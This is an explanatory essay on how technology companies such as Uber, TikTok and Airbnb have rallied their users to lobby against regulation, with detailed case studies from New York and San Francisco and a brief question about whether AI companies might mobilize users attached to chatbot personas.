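# Tech Platforms Mobilizing Loyal Users Against Regulators

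## What does it mean for a technology company to mobilize its users?

In the spring of 2025, the Uber app showed people in Colorado a pop-up message warning that a "CO bill may force Uber to shut down statewide" and urging them to "take action" by asking their legislators to oppose it, according to Westword's *Colorado Lawmakers “Beg” Governor to Sign Rideshare Safety Bill*. The bill's lead sponsor, Representative Jenny Willford, had said that a Lyft driver sexually assaulted her. Her bill would have required background checks on drivers every six months and quicker answers to complaints and police inquiries. Eighty of the hundred legislators voted for it. Uber said it would leave the state if the bill became law, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on May 23.

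It is hard to tell how much the messages influenced the veto. Uber sent them to hundreds of thousands of riders, and CPR News' *Gov. Polis rejects rideshare safety bill prompted by sexual assault* (2025) concluded that the company's threat to leave had influenced Polis, who wrote that he wanted Uber and Lyft to keep operating in the state. But Polis had already objected that the bill raised privacy concerns and conflicted with other laws, and his administration had testified against it in committee. Willford later sponsored a successor bill, which became law in 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Transportation Network Company Consumer Protection* (2026).

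Uber's pop-up is an example of user mobilization, a company's effort to get its own users to press public officials for the policy it wants. It is a form of corporate grassroots lobbying, in which a company recruits, funds or coordinates citizens, whether or not they are customers, to speak to officials on its behalf. Until recently this kind of lobbying was mostly North American, and Policy@Manchester (2024) lists tobacco, pharmaceutical, and food and drink companies among its most prominent practitioners. Public affairs consultancies in the United States turned it into a business during the 1980s, according to sociologist Luke Yates's *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation* (2021).

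Apps make it easier for customers to reach officials. In March 2024 Congress was considering a bill that would require TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores. According to CBS News' *TikTok told users to contact their representatives*, TikTok sent some users a notification that led to a page asking for their zip code, which then gave them a direct link to call their representative. The message said Congress was "planning a total ban of TikTok." The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to TikTok* (2024), from two of the bill's backers, called this deceptive because the bill left room for a sale. TikTok chose when to prompt users, identified each caller's representative and supplied the description of the bill that callers acted on.

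Ordinary lobbying relies on professionals who speak to officials directly, often in private. Many companies do this while also mobilizing their users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that when Washington, D.C., held up Waymo's robotaxis, the company paid the firms of two well-connected lobbyists $10,000 a month each and encouraged supporters to write to city hall. The retainers appear in disclosure filings, but Yates found that most of the world's lobbying registers would have no entry for the letters.

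Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is corporate grassroots lobbying that hides the company's role and passes for independent citizen action. Streetsblog NYC's *Inside Instacart's Astro Turf Group Opposing Worker Minimum Wage* (2025) applied the word to a group that it linked to the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Uber's pop-up did not hide the company's role from riders, but a legislator who opens the resulting emails sees the names of constituents and may not know who prompted them to write. A campaign is astroturfing if the company does not disclose its role, even when the people who send the letters it drafted mean every word.

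Corporate grassroots lobbying also differs from protests that users or other citizens start themselves. Both occurred during a 2015 public consultation in India over Facebook's plan to offer Free Basics, a free, stripped-down package of online services. Save the Internet, a loose coalition of technology workers and other young professionals, opposed the plan as a breach of net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Both sides urged people to send comments to the telecommunications regulator, and Facebook spent $45 million on publicity. According to *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2020), the regulator objected to the company's "self-appointed spokesmanship" for its users and accused it of reducing the consultation to an "orchestrated opinion poll." The regulator ruled against Free Basics in February 2016. If a company begins to fund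 or coordinate a protest that it did not start, the protest becomes corporate grassroots lobbying from then on.

### Four forms

Yates interviewed twenty-one former Airbnb public policy staff, who had worked across fourteen countries, and gathered examples from other companies. He sorts the ways companies mobilize users into four forms, which they usually use one at a time but sometimes combine.

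The simplest form of mobilization is a short burst of petitions or form letters in response to a specific threat. In 2017, Transport for London declined to renew Uber's licence over safety concerns, and the head of Uber in the UK launched a petition under the hashtag #SaveYourUber. When the city of Santa Monica brought a criminal complaint against the scooter company Bird, Bird sent a notification through its app that let riders flood local lawmakers with emails of support. Yates objects that the company has a monopoly on what its users hear about the dispute, and that it reaches them through data they gave for another purpose, which he considers unethical and in some cases probably illegal.

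A company can also partner with an established, well-regarded group. Uber offered promotions to Mothers Against Drunk Driving and ran a joint media campaign with the group. It also gave the group money, and Yates reports that the donations led to a letter-writing campaign against a California proposal to make Uber carry commercial insurance. Such a group has its own cause, and a ride-hailing company can plausibly claim to help reduce drunk driving. But once the group has taken the company's money, outsiders can no longer be sure whether the views it expresses are its own or the company's.

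If no suitable group exists, the company can create one. Yates calls these front groups and includes the clubs that Airbnb set up for its hosts, as well as Peers, a now defunct organization whose founding members included Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Journalists and officials regularly mistake front groups for independent campaigns. Building a front group takes far more staff and time than a petition does, and its members may disagree with the company. Some Airbnb hosts did, about taxes or about landlords with many properties, and the organizers had to keep them from saying so in public.

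The last form is the curated story. Staff look for users whose experiences support the company's case, help them shape and rehearse their accounts, and put them in front of legislators, courts and reporters. The stories may be true in every detail, but Yates objects that the company picks them for their appeal, so a hearing full of people who rent out a spare room to pay the bills can give officials a false idea of where the revenue comes from. This form is also the hardest to study, because outsiders can seldom establish what part the company played in choosing or editing a story.

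### Platform power

All four forms require a company to act. Culpepper and Thelen describe a political influence that a company may have before it acts, because officials expect its many users to oppose rules that threaten the service. They call this platform power and contrast it with two older explanations of why business gets its way. Instrumental power works through lobbying, donations and contacts. Structural power rests on the fear that firms will invest elsewhere and take jobs with them. They argue that neither explanation fits a company like Google very well, since it employs relatively few people and nobody expects it to stop investing in its search engine because of a new rule.

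Culpepper and Thelen argue that once a platform reaches a certain size, people rely on it in their daily lives, using it through a phone they carry everywhere. They contrast platforms with U.S. Steel, which Americans depended on but felt no affection for, and Lego, which people love but could manage without. Customers both depend on a successful platform and feel affection for it, so they tend to see a regulator as someone who wants to take a good thing away. Customers of an electricity monopoly, by contrast, want the state to hold the company in check.

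Officials then have to consider that users are also voters, who are likely to notice if a regulation makes rides scarcer or deliveries slower. This makes officials more cautious, and they decide against proposing some regulations. The company doesn't have to run a campaign, or even threaten one, for this to happen.

That last step is the most interesting part of the theory and the hardest to check, because a rule that nobody proposes leaves no record, and an official who holds back out of fear of users looks much like one who agrees with the company. Culpepper and Thelen describe their work as primarily conceptual, and most of their cases are open fights in which companies did campaign. The cases do support a narrower claim, that users help a company only if they vote for the officials in question. Uber's riders mostly live in the city that regulates Uber, whereas Airbnb's guests come from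 elsewhere, and city governments in several countries have been tougher on Airbnb than on Uber. Airbnb responded by taking its case to the European Union, where the travellers and the regulator share a jurisdiction.

Culpepper and Thelen name two weaknesses in platform power. The first is any event that divides users from the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the servers of Google, Facebook and other companies. The European Parliament was then working on the GDPR, a privacy law that had received little public attention. Users now saw the platforms as siding with the agencies that were watching them, and the outcry helped strengthen the law. Facebook went through something similar in 2018, after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In one poll of American adults,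 56% named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, against 5% for Google. California passed a broad online privacy law soon afterwards.

The second weakness is that some issues make people think as citizens instead of consumers. Uber's opponents in Denmark talked about tax. Taxi companies suggested that Uber's low prices rested on tax evasion by its drivers, and the country's largest union paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman," a cheerful Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law keep pointing out what he is doing to the welfare state. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. A Dane who liked cheap rides could still conclude that Uber was not paying its share, and Uber lost. Experiments in Japan give the idea some independent support. Prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised their support for free trade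 by up to 9%. Both weaknesses may be temporary. Culpepper and Thelen remark that angry consumers have short memories, and they expect courts and competition authorities, which do not answer to voters, to be the more durable check.

Yates disagrees with Culpepper and Thelen about how new this is. In *The Practices of Platform Power* (2025), he uses "platform power" to mean the mobilizing itself and argues that platforms have refined an older corporate tradition, chiefly through their direct connection to users and the data they hold. Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. In Culpepper and Thelen's sense, a company can have platform power without ever messaging its users, and mobilizing them is one way to use that power.

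### Changing the law as a business plan

Some companies need that power from their first day. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title phrase for going into a business with a plan that depends in significant part on changing the law. The paper contrasts this with lobbying by older firms. Carmakers have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, but they weren't founded on plans to repeal laws that made cars illegal. Uber, by contrast, entered cities where taxi rules arguably forbade its service, and Tesla set out to sell cars directly to drivers although many states required sales through independent dealers.

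Companies of this kind typically start in a legal gray area without asking permission, then try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react. Rapid growth brings in revenue and users who will complain if the service stops. When a regulator does act, the company calls on those users. Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article describes what happened after Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to cease operations. Uber sent its customers in the state the contact details of the official involved, who rarely heard from the public, and hundreds of them wrote within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. As in Colorado, users and professional lobbyists applied pressure at the same time, so the outcome alone cannot show which of them caused it.

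The draft also sets out what makes a user base easy to mobilize. The business must be able to add users quickly. It should communicate with them often, through a channel that can carry a political message. It should also know where they live so that it can direct each one to the right representative. It helps if some users are affluent, since American policy responds more to high earners, and if others have sympathetic stories. The users must also care enough to act. Barry and Pollman expect them to be more willing when the company touches "feelings of identity or more significant needs," as with drivers and landlords whose income depended on an app.

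### The question about AI

Chatbots can affect those feelings more directly than a ride or a rented room does. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance, though people also grow fond of general-purpose assistants. They usually come to know a persona, which is the stable character, voice and style that a chatbot presents to a user. An attached user has an emotional bond with a particular chatbot, model or persona and would feel its removal as a loss. That loss can come from model retirement, the withdrawal of an AI model from use by company choice or government order. A safety rule that changes how a model talks can have a similar effect, even if the model stays in use.

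A constituency is a group of people who share a political demand, act on it, and are numerous or active enough for officials to take into account. Could AI companies turn attached users into a constituency against forced model retirements, safety rules or limits on personas? Barry and Pollman's point about identity suggests that such users would be unusually willing to act. But the first weakness Culpepper and Thelen identify suggests that companies may have trouble mobilizing them, because AI companies also retire models for their own reasons, and a user who loses a companion that way has a grievance against the company.

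## How did Uber beat a New York cap in 2015 and lose to one in 2018?

Uber twice fought New York Mayor Bill de Blasio over limits on its growth, and asked its riders for help both times. In July 2015 the mayor dropped the proposed cap the day before the vote. In August 2018 the City Council passed a cap by 39 votes to 6. Because the company, the city and the mayor were the same, it is easier than usual to examine what had changed.

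### The 2015 bill

New York limits the number of yellow taxis through tradable licenses called medallions. In 2015 it had no such limit on most for-hire vehicles, a category that covers Uber, Lyft and traditional car services. Two council members, Ydanis Rodriguez and Stephen Levin, introduced a bill to restrict new licenses for these vehicles for up to a year while the city studied their effects. The limit applied to each base, the licensed dispatch operation to which a vehicle belongs. A base with more than 500 vehicles could grow by only 1% during the study (Lorenzetti 2015, *Uber faces off with New York mayor*). Uber had ten bases of that size and said they were growing by about 3% a month. Quartz reported that Uber calculated it could add 201 cars in the year, fewer than were joining in a week.

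Meera Joshi, who chaired the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, argued for the bill before the Council on June 30. In *Testimony of Meera Joshi* (Joshi, 2015), she said the city had nearly 63,000 for-hire vehicles, 25,000 more than in 2011, and was licensing another 2,000 every month. Seventy-two percent of their pickups were in the most congested part of Manhattan. Average traffic speeds in Manhattan had fallen from 9.35 miles an hour in 2010 to 8.51 in 2014. Joshi conceded that this correlation did not prove the added vehicles had slowed traffic, but she wanted to stop the growth while the city investigated the cause.

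Uber said the mayor was protecting the taxi industry, which had given more than $500,000 to his 2013 campaign, according to Bloomberg News figures cited by Gothamist (2015). In a blog post, Uber traced the bill to a proposal by a medallion owners' trade group. Joshi answered that the limit would apply to all 893 for-hire companies, and that the city was then in court against medallion owners who wanted to keep Uber from serving passengers promptly.

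### The "de Blasio" view

On July 16, a week before the scheduled vote, Uber added a button labeled "DE BLASIO" to the bottom of its New York app, next to the ones for black cars and food delivery (Newcomer and Verhage, 2015). Riders who selected it saw either no cars or a 25-minute wait, with labels such as "NO CARS-SEE WHY." Tapping through brought up a message that this was "what Uber will look like in NYC" if the mayor's bill passed. There, Uber asked riders to email the mayor and the Council (The Washington Times, 2015). The app then led directly to a petition against the bill (Edward Walker, *The Uber-ization of Activism*), so riders could lobby the city in a few taps without knowing the bill's number or any council member's name.

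City Hall replied to riders who signed Uber's petition, and one of them, Joseph Armao, posted the response on his blog in *UBER Petitions & Responses from the Mayors Office* (Armao, 2015). In it, the first deputy mayor, Anthony Shorris, called Uber's campaign misleading and assured riders that nobody was banning Uber and that the service they used today would still be there in the months ahead. Armao replied with a tirade about cronyism and the free market, so at least one signer had views that did not come from Uber's app.

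The 25-minute figure was central to this campaign, and it was open to dispute. An Uber spokesman told Quartz that it was "a rough estimate" of waits after a year under the cap, based on the 25,000 New Yorkers who were trying the app for the first time each week. At that rate Uber would gain 1.3 million riders in a year, on top of the 2 million it already had in the city, while its fleet barely grew. Waits would certainly lengthen in that case. Quartz thought the cap would clearly harm Uber's service but found it hard to say whether waits would be as long as the app showed.

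But the estimate seems to assume that a fixed number of licenses means a fixed supply of rides, and Joshi had explained to the Council two weeks earlier why it doesn't. Many licensed vehicles were off the road for part of the day. A base could take on vehicles from other bases, send each car on more trips, or add a second driver for another shift. Uber's fares also rise when cars are scarce, which deters some riders and shortens the wait for the rest. In December 2014, when the city had nearly 7,000 fewer for-hire vehicles, Uber had reported median waits of only 2 minutes 25 seconds in Manhattan and 3 minutes 8 seconds in the outer boroughs. The waits predicted in the app were eight to ten times as long. The message also gave no date, so riders could easily think the long waits would start as soon as the bill passed.

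### The rest of the campaign

The app was one part of a large and expensive operation. When the bill appeared, Uber's lobbyist told Josh Mohrer, the company's New York manager, that it was "definitely going to pass," Mohrer later recalled in City & State New York's *The rise and fall of the asshole startup*. Uber turned to Bradley Tusk, who had run Michael Bloomberg's re-election campaign for mayor and had advised Uber since 2011. *Tusk Strategies' Campaign for Uber in New York City*, a business-school case (Persico and Tusk, 2016), describes the assignment as mobilizing thousands of drivers and riders within weeks. David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, was Uber's chief adviser and public voice. He first tried to negotiate, meeting Shorris in July with other Uber leaders, and the company sharpened its attacks only after that meeting failed, according to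 Insurance Journal's *Dispute Simmering Between Uber, de Blasio Over Access to NYC Streets* (2015).

Uber aimed its campaign at the mayor's own supporters. De Blasio had won office as a progressive, with strong backing from Black and Latino voters, and Uber argued that his cap would hurt those voters. Its television commercials featured drivers talking about their work, and no one in them was white, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015). Uber said the cap would destroy 10,000 jobs, many of them for immigrants and minorities, and would strand people in outer-borough neighborhoods where yellow taxis seldom stop. It sent mailers and automated calls to the constituents of key council members. Plouffe organized a meeting at Sylvia's, a well-known restaurant in Harlem, and sought out the civil rights leader Al Sharpton. Some of Uber's consultants had used the same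 approach a year earlier in a campaign for charter schools that forced de Blasio to back down.

Uber's drivers mattered as much as its riders. They appeared in the commercials and at rallies, which made it harder to present the fight as the city against a company that WNYC said was worth $50 billion. The 10,000 jobs were for drivers Uber planned to recruit by the end of the year. Joshi pointed out that new drivers could still find work on existing vehicles, so the figure was an upper limit on the jobs the cap could prevent. Cab drivers joined unions and community groups at a rally for the mayor on July 21, but their coalition had far less money for advertising than Uber, whose advertising budget Insurance Journal (2015) put at $3 million. De Blasio declined Uber's challenge to a live debate, saying that he did not debate with private corporations.

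Counts of the emails sent to the city differ. In a July 23 thank-you email to customers, reproduced in The Awl's *Customer Supported*, Uber claimed 49,239 emails to City Hall and the Council, and 18,623 people speaking up on Twitter. Walker gives 17,000 emails. The gap may come from different cut-off dates, or from counting an email once for each office that received it. Neither figure comes from the officials who received the emails. If each email came from a different person, even the higher figure would represent only about 2.5% of Uber's riders in the city.

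Council members received a lot of messages, but from only a small share of Uber's customers. The button probably had more influence through press coverage than through those messages. It was a novelty with the mayor's name on it, and national outlets covered it within hours, repeating the 25-minute wait. Uber also reported that 35,000 people had signed up as riders in the final week, a record for the city, so the political campaign may also have worked as advertising.

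### The city's retreat

On July 22, the eve of the vote, the city and Uber announced a deal. According to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Statement from First Deputy Mayor Anthony Shorris* (2015), the city would finish a traffic study by the end of November, and the Council would set the cap aside until then. Uber would share more data than before, "maintain its approximate current rate of growth," and take part in a wider review of the taxi and for-hire industries. The growth promise required little of Uber, because its large bases had been growing at about 3% a month and the bill would have limited them to 1% for the whole study.

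Accounts differ on whether the mayor had the votes. WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles*, a New York Times report from 2018, states that by the end he clearly did not. Shortly after winning, Tusk said in Quartz's *Seven questions for the strategist who orchestrates Uber's political victories* that he thought the mayor did have them. Tusk had taken Uber stock as payment and was starting a firm to sell this kind of help, so he stood to benefit if the win looked difficult. Uber's thank-you email lists only 12 of the 51 council members as opponents of the cap, but it omits Corey Johnson, who also opposed the bill and later became Council speaker.

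The same list shows how much help Uber had from politicians, including Governor Andrew Cuomo, the city comptroller, two members of Congress and the borough presidents of Brooklyn and the Bronx. Cuomo was a frequent rival of the mayor and needed no encouragement from riders to oppose him. Riders' emails may still have made it safer for these politicians to side with Uber, but the politicians were also hearing from lobbyists and watching the commercials. The app view had also been running for only six days when the mayor settled.

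Polling is weaker evidence that the fight hurt de Blasio than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2015) reported that he was "slipping" after a bitter July. The survey itself, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Cuomo, Stringer Top de Blasio Among New Yorkers* (2015), found that 44% of voters approved of him and 44% disapproved, compared with 44% and 40% in May. The four-point rise in disapproval is about the margin of error for a change between two polls of this size. His approval had already dropped by five points between January and May, before the fight began. Cuomo, who had sided with Uber, fell from 71% to 58% between January and August, so other things were plainly weighing on politicians that year. Interviewing began on July 30, after the deal, so these results could not have made the mayor give in.

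The same survey's questions about Uber drew answers more favorable to the company. Sixty-five percent of voters thought taxi donations were behind the effort to limit Uber, and only 18% thought the effort was in the city's best interest. Fifty-three percent said a limit would not reduce congestion. These were Uber's arguments almost word for word. But nobody had asked the same questions before the commercials ran, and New Yorkers had disliked the yellow taxi industry for years, so the results don't distinguish people Uber persuaded from people who already agreed.

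The New York City Mayor's Office's *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016) gave the 53% some support on congestion. It concluded that app-based services contributed to congestion in central Manhattan but had not caused its recent increase, which it attributed to deliveries, construction and population growth. Rides booked by app had mostly replaced yellow taxi rides there, so the total distance driven was flat. The study also concluded that further growth in app-based rides could make traffic somewhat worse, especially if it drew people away from subways and buses.

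### What had changed by 2018

The number of vehicles associated with Uber in New York grew from about 21,000 in July 2015 to 77,000 at the end of 2018, according to City & State. WRAL reported that by August 2018 the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, over 80,000 of which worked with ride-hailing apps. The 2015 victory was therefore very valuable to Uber, even though it was temporary.

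The growth left more cars competing for each fare, and one study found that for-hire vehicles in the central business district were empty 40% of the time. Uber had also cut its fares in New York at least twice, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Yellow taxi drivers lost business to the apps, and at least six taxi drivers died by suicide within several months. Friends and relatives linked the deaths to the difficulty of earning a living. Johnson, now the speaker, offered public support after each vigil and presented the drivers' situation as the main reason to act. Uber's own drivers supported the new bills, which combined a cap with a guarantee of minimum pay.

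The new cap's terms were stricter than the old one's. According to the NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission's *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year* (2018), it stopped all new for-hire licenses for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and let existing license holders keep theirs. But it was much harder to make riders afraid of it. Johnson kept repeating that the number of cars on the road would stay the same. The Los Angeles Times noted that with so many cars already there, nobody worried about being unable to get one.

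Uber's representatives phoned riders at home anyway and offered to connect them to a local official so that they could say "I support Uber," according to Corbett's *Uber Is Calling Customers at Home to Rally Support in NYC* (2018). When a BuzzFeed reporter who got a call declined the offer, the representative asked whether she wanted fares to go up. The app also displayed the message "Higher prices and increased wait times." Some riders were annoyed, and one thought the call was a scam. The Los Angeles Times concluded that riders did not rally to Uber, though it gave no count of calls or emails. On the day of the vote, a reporter quoted in Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* saw many supporters of the bills and little or no sign of the app companies.

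Uber also ran a gentler campaign. Dara Khosrowshahi had replaced Travis Kalanick as chief executive in 2017, after a year of scandals, and was trying to repair relations with governments. The company relied on Sharpton and other civil rights leaders, who argued that a cap would harm minority riders outside Manhattan, and chose not to attack de Blasio or bring up taxi donations. Several council members said they shared the concern about riders, and the bill allowed the taxi commission to add licenses in areas where service suffered. Cuomo did not intervene this time. At a rally with the mayor the next day, Johnson said he had been wrong to oppose the cap in 2015.

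### Coalitions and other explanations

The most systematic attempt to explain the New York case is political scientist Timo Seidl's *The politics of platform capitalism* (2022). It uses discourse network analysis, which maps who agrees with whom in a public debate. A researcher records each statement in a set of texts, typically newspaper articles, as a speaker, a claim, and whether the speaker accepts or rejects it. Two speakers who take the same position on a claim get a link, which grows stronger with each further claim on which their positions match. Clusters of well-connected speakers are the coalitions. Repeating this for a later period shows who has changed sides and which claims unite each coalition.

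Seidl concludes that a regulation's success depends on whether the actors involved can mobilize a broad coalition, and that the stories they tell affect who joins. New York fits this well. In 2015 Uber's side included riders, many drivers, the governor and a number of Black and Latino politicians, who could all accept a story in which the mayor was repaying taxi owners at the expense of jobs and service in neglected neighborhoods. The mayor's side included his own officials, taxi drivers and some unions, but few voters believed his story about traffic. Even the taxi industry was divided, since a group of 5,300 medallion owners said it opposed his cap.

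By 2018 the mayor's side had a better argument, one that taxi drivers, Uber drivers and people stuck in traffic could all support. On the day of the vote, de Blasio described a crisis "driving working New Yorkers into poverty and our streets into gridlock" (New York City Mayor's Office, *Statement from Mayor de Blasio on City Council Passage*, 2018). Uber still had its civil rights allies, but it had lost the support of its drivers and the governor, and its riders were mostly silent. Losing the drivers did the most damage, because Uber's jobs argument made no sense once the people who held those jobs wanted the cap.

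Politicians like to be on the winning side, so a broad coalition may be partly a sign that a bill will pass as well as a reason it does. The 39 votes in 2018 surely included some members who joined late. The change among the drivers is better evidence for this explanation, because they had a clear economic reason for it that did not depend on the Council's likely vote.

Tusk blamed the new management, telling the Los Angeles Times that Uber had lost the ability to win "a bare-knuckle fight." Uber did hold back in 2018, and nobody can say how a harsher campaign would have gone. But it would have had to turn at least 14 of the 39 votes for the cap, with the drivers on the other side. The old methods had also left resentment. One Uber employee said of the "scorched-earth" campaign that "we paid for it." Councilwoman Karen Koslowitz, who remembered fliers from 2015 accusing her of wanting to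 kill 10,000 jobs, voted for the cap.

Damage to Uber's reputation clearly played some part. In January 2017 a hashtag urging people to delete the app spread after critics accused Uber of profiting from a taxi drivers' protest against President Trump's order barring certain refugees. Yet New Yorkers kept using ride-hailing apps more, and daily app rides overtook yellow taxi rides by the end of 2016. More people depended on Uber in 2018, which on a simple reading of platform power should have made it stronger, but they were less willing to act on its behalf. Many of them disliked the company by then, and the cap threatened them much less.

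Better evidence about traffic can explain only part of the result. The fleet had grown by more than half since 2015, and supporters of the cap could point to falling subway ridership, which the transit authority blamed partly on for-hire vehicles. But the Council acted without proof that the apps were causing congestion. As in 2015, the cap was partly meant to give the city time to study the problem, and the city's last full study had mostly cleared the apps.

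*The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) argues that Uber's power comes from its position as a go-between for many other actors, and that the regulation already in place when Uber arrives shapes how much it can do with that power. In New York, Madrid and Berlin, Valdez finds Uber adapting to local rules while continuing to challenge them. Uber had accepted licensed drivers and vehicles in New York, so the city could limit its growth by issuing no more licenses. This helps explain why New York could use a cap at all, but not why the cap failed in 2015 and passed in 2018, because the licensing system was in place both times.

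Uber may also have had less to lose. A freeze on licenses made it harder for new competitors to enter the market, and Uber planned to keep growing by attracting drivers from other companies. Even so, it later sued the city over the cap.

Bruce Schaller, a former deputy transportation commissioner, told City & State that Uber's early style of campaign "works once," because everyone catches on. That may be true within one city, where the same officials remember the fliers. It seems less likely to be true in general, since Uber sent Colorado riders a similar warning about a bill in 2025, and the governor vetoed it.

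## How did Airbnb organize its hosts into a political movement?

Airbnb asked its hosts to attend meetings, testify at hearings and recruit other hosts, and it hired professional organizers to get them to take part. This was more than Uber asked of most of its riders in New York, who only had to email or call. Airbnb's hosts had more reason to agree than Uber's riders did, because they earned money through the site. Airbnb developed much of this approach in San Francisco in 2015, while fighting a ballot measure called Proposition F.

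San Francisco had just legalized rentals of fewer than 30 days, under a law that took effect that February. Hosts were supposed to register with the city, and some local lawmakers complained that few did. Time reported that Proposition F would have limited each listing to 75 days of rentals a year, strengthened enforcement and given neighbors an incentive to sue hosts who broke the rules.

Airbnb spent $8 million to $9 million to defeat it, depending on the account. It bought television advertising and hired consultants, researchers and eleven full-time campaigners who had worked on Barack Obama's election campaigns. By the company's own count, which Yates reports, they made 32,000 phone calls to the city's 6,500 hosts, about five each, and spoke with 105,000 people. Several hundred hosts went to protests and hearings. Airbnb also sought support from its guests. According to its records,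 about 150,000 people in the city had hosted or stayed through the site, and its polling suggested that they were far more likely than others to take its side.

Some hosts campaigned on their own. Eric Meyerson rented out his family's guest cottage for up to 20 days a month to help pay for his mother-in-law's care, and the 75-day limit would have cost him much of the $15,000 a year the cottage brought in. More than 100,000 people read his online essay against the measure, in an election in which about 200,000 voted. Meyerson disliked Airbnb's advertisements and told the news site Splinter, "We were doing it for ourselves," but Airbnb included his essay in its victory presentation.

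Voters rejected Proposition F by 55% to 45%, a margin of about 20,000 votes. Either Airbnb's users or the television advertising could have accounted for that margin. However, one set of ads went badly enough that the company apologized for it. In those ads, Airbnb had boasted about the hotel taxes it collected and suggested how the city might spend them.

### From one city to hundreds of clubs

Chris Lehane, a former adviser to Bill Clinton and Al Gore, had joined Airbnb that year to run its policy team. After the vote, he compared the political strength of Airbnb's users to that of the National Rifle Association and announced that the company would set up home sharing clubs, local associations of hosts, in 100 cities during 2016. He thought hosts would be more loyal than Uber's drivers because Uber set its drivers' fares and commission, while hosts set their own prices and, by his figure,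 kept 97 cents of every dollar.

Hosts had begun organizing before Lehane got involved. Peter Kwan, a retired law professor, had founded San Francisco's club on his own, and its members knocked on doors during campaigns and went whitewater rafting together at other times. In Barcelona, an association of hosts had petitioned and protested against the city's restrictions. Douglas Atkin, then Airbnb's head of community, boasted to a conference in 2014 that the association had changed how the media covered the dispute, and Airbnb's Barcelona team later trained many of the company's European organizers. Lehane added money, staff and a target. By mid-2016, Time reported, Airbnb had more than 60 clubs and nearly 100 people working on mobilization.

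The company eventually met its target, and Yates puts the later total at 350 to 400 clubs. Airbnb claimed over 400 clubs with 3,000 members on its promotional pages, but reported 349 clubs in the filing for its 2020 stock market listing. The average club had fewer than nine members. Many listed only one or two, and some seem never to have met. The larger ones were in cities where Airbnb was fighting regulation. Barcelona and San Francisco had six clubs each, and New York and Paris had four each, while most places had one. The clubs gave Airbnb a small core of trained people in the cities that mattered to it, rather than a mass membership, and its staff could telephone all the other hosts before a vote.

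### How an organizer recruited a host

Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from Yates's interviews with 21 former policy staff. Fifteen had been community organizers, who set up and ran the clubs, and two had headed public policy for several countries. He interviewed nearly all of them between April 2019 and October 2020, after they had left, and changed their names. He compared their accounts with one another, with executives' speeches and with more than 110 job advertisements. People who agree to talk about a former employer may be more critical than those who don't, and Yates did not interview hosts. But organizers who had worked on different continents described much the same routine.

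An organizer began with a neighborhood and a list of its hosts and their phone numbers. The team typically called every host in the city, looking for people who had one listing, needed the income and had a good story to tell, such as an artist or someone who had lost a job or fallen ill. Organizers avoided landlords with several properties. One organizer in southern Europe told Yates, "My mission was actually to keep them away."

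Promising hosts then went through what staff called the "three date" model. The first meeting was lunch at Airbnb's office, with small talk and an invitation to a social event. The second was at the host's home or a nearby café, where organizers asked how hosts got on with their parents, whether they could make ends meet, and what the hardest thing they had been through was. Organizers talked about their own lives in return, and one told hosts about living on sandwiches when money ran short. Many interviewees described these relationships as friendships, and they may well have been, but the organizers were also gathering material for hearings.

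Airbnb gradually asked more of its hosts, following what organizers call a mobilization curve. A host might begin by signing a petition or coming for a drink, then write to a politician, meet one, testify, and finally recruit other hosts. An organizer on the American East Coast asked hosts how involved they wanted to be from 1 to 10, where 1 meant signing a petition and 10 meant throwing a party for other hosts and going to a hearing. Staff recorded what they learned in election campaign software and used those records to choose speakers.

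Airbnb often trained hosts on Saturday mornings, with bagels and a presentation on how to talk to a city council. Before one hearing, policy staff flew in from other cities for a full day of rehearsals. They went through each host's story and suggested what to stress, what to leave out and what to ask for. In one central European city, the suggested request was a limit of about 120 days a year on letting a home while its owner was away. Staff chartered buses to hearings in a state capital because they had learned that a $12 fare was enough to keep people at home. They also made placards after hardly anyone came to a sign-making party.

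Airbnb's staff also joined the protests. One organizer who wore an Airbnb T-shirt had to change because the company did not want people to know its employees were there. This was astroturfing, but Airbnb was not always so secretive. When Yates sent the company his report, it replied that it had announced the clubs at a press conference in 2015 and that they had "always worked closely" with its teams. But its website called them independent and host-led.

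Organizers were less choosy about which hosts they invited when they needed a crowd, which could backfire. One new organizer was supposed to bring fifteen hosts to a first event and brought about 200. The meeting got out of hand because, as the organizer put it, "70% of their hatred is at city hall, but 30% is at Airbnb."

### The hosts on show and the listings on the site

To show how untypical the hosts at hearings were, Yates points out that 59% of Airbnb's listings worldwide are professional offers, while only 8% are a single room in someone's home. These figures come from *Current state and development of Airbnb accommodation offer in 167 countries* (Adamiak, 2019). Adamiak used a program to copy listings from Airbnb's website in autumn 2018 and again a year later. He kept the 3.58 million that appeared to have had a guest review within the past year and sorted them by whether the listing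 was a room or an entire home, and whether the host had other listings.

| | Room | Entire home |
|---|---|---|
| Host has one listing | 7.9% | 33.2% |
| Host has more than one listing | 17.5% | 41.5% |

The 59% in the bottom row counts any host with more than one listing as professional. That would include someone who lists two spare bedrooms separately or who also looks after a relative's apartment. The measure can also miss professionals. An entire home from a host with one listing may be an investment property where nobody lives, and some landlords spread their properties over several accounts to avoid local rules. Adamiak warns that listing data alone cannot cleanly separate professionals from amateurs. The 8% is also a narrow measure of home sharing, because it leaves out people who let their whole home while they are on holiday.

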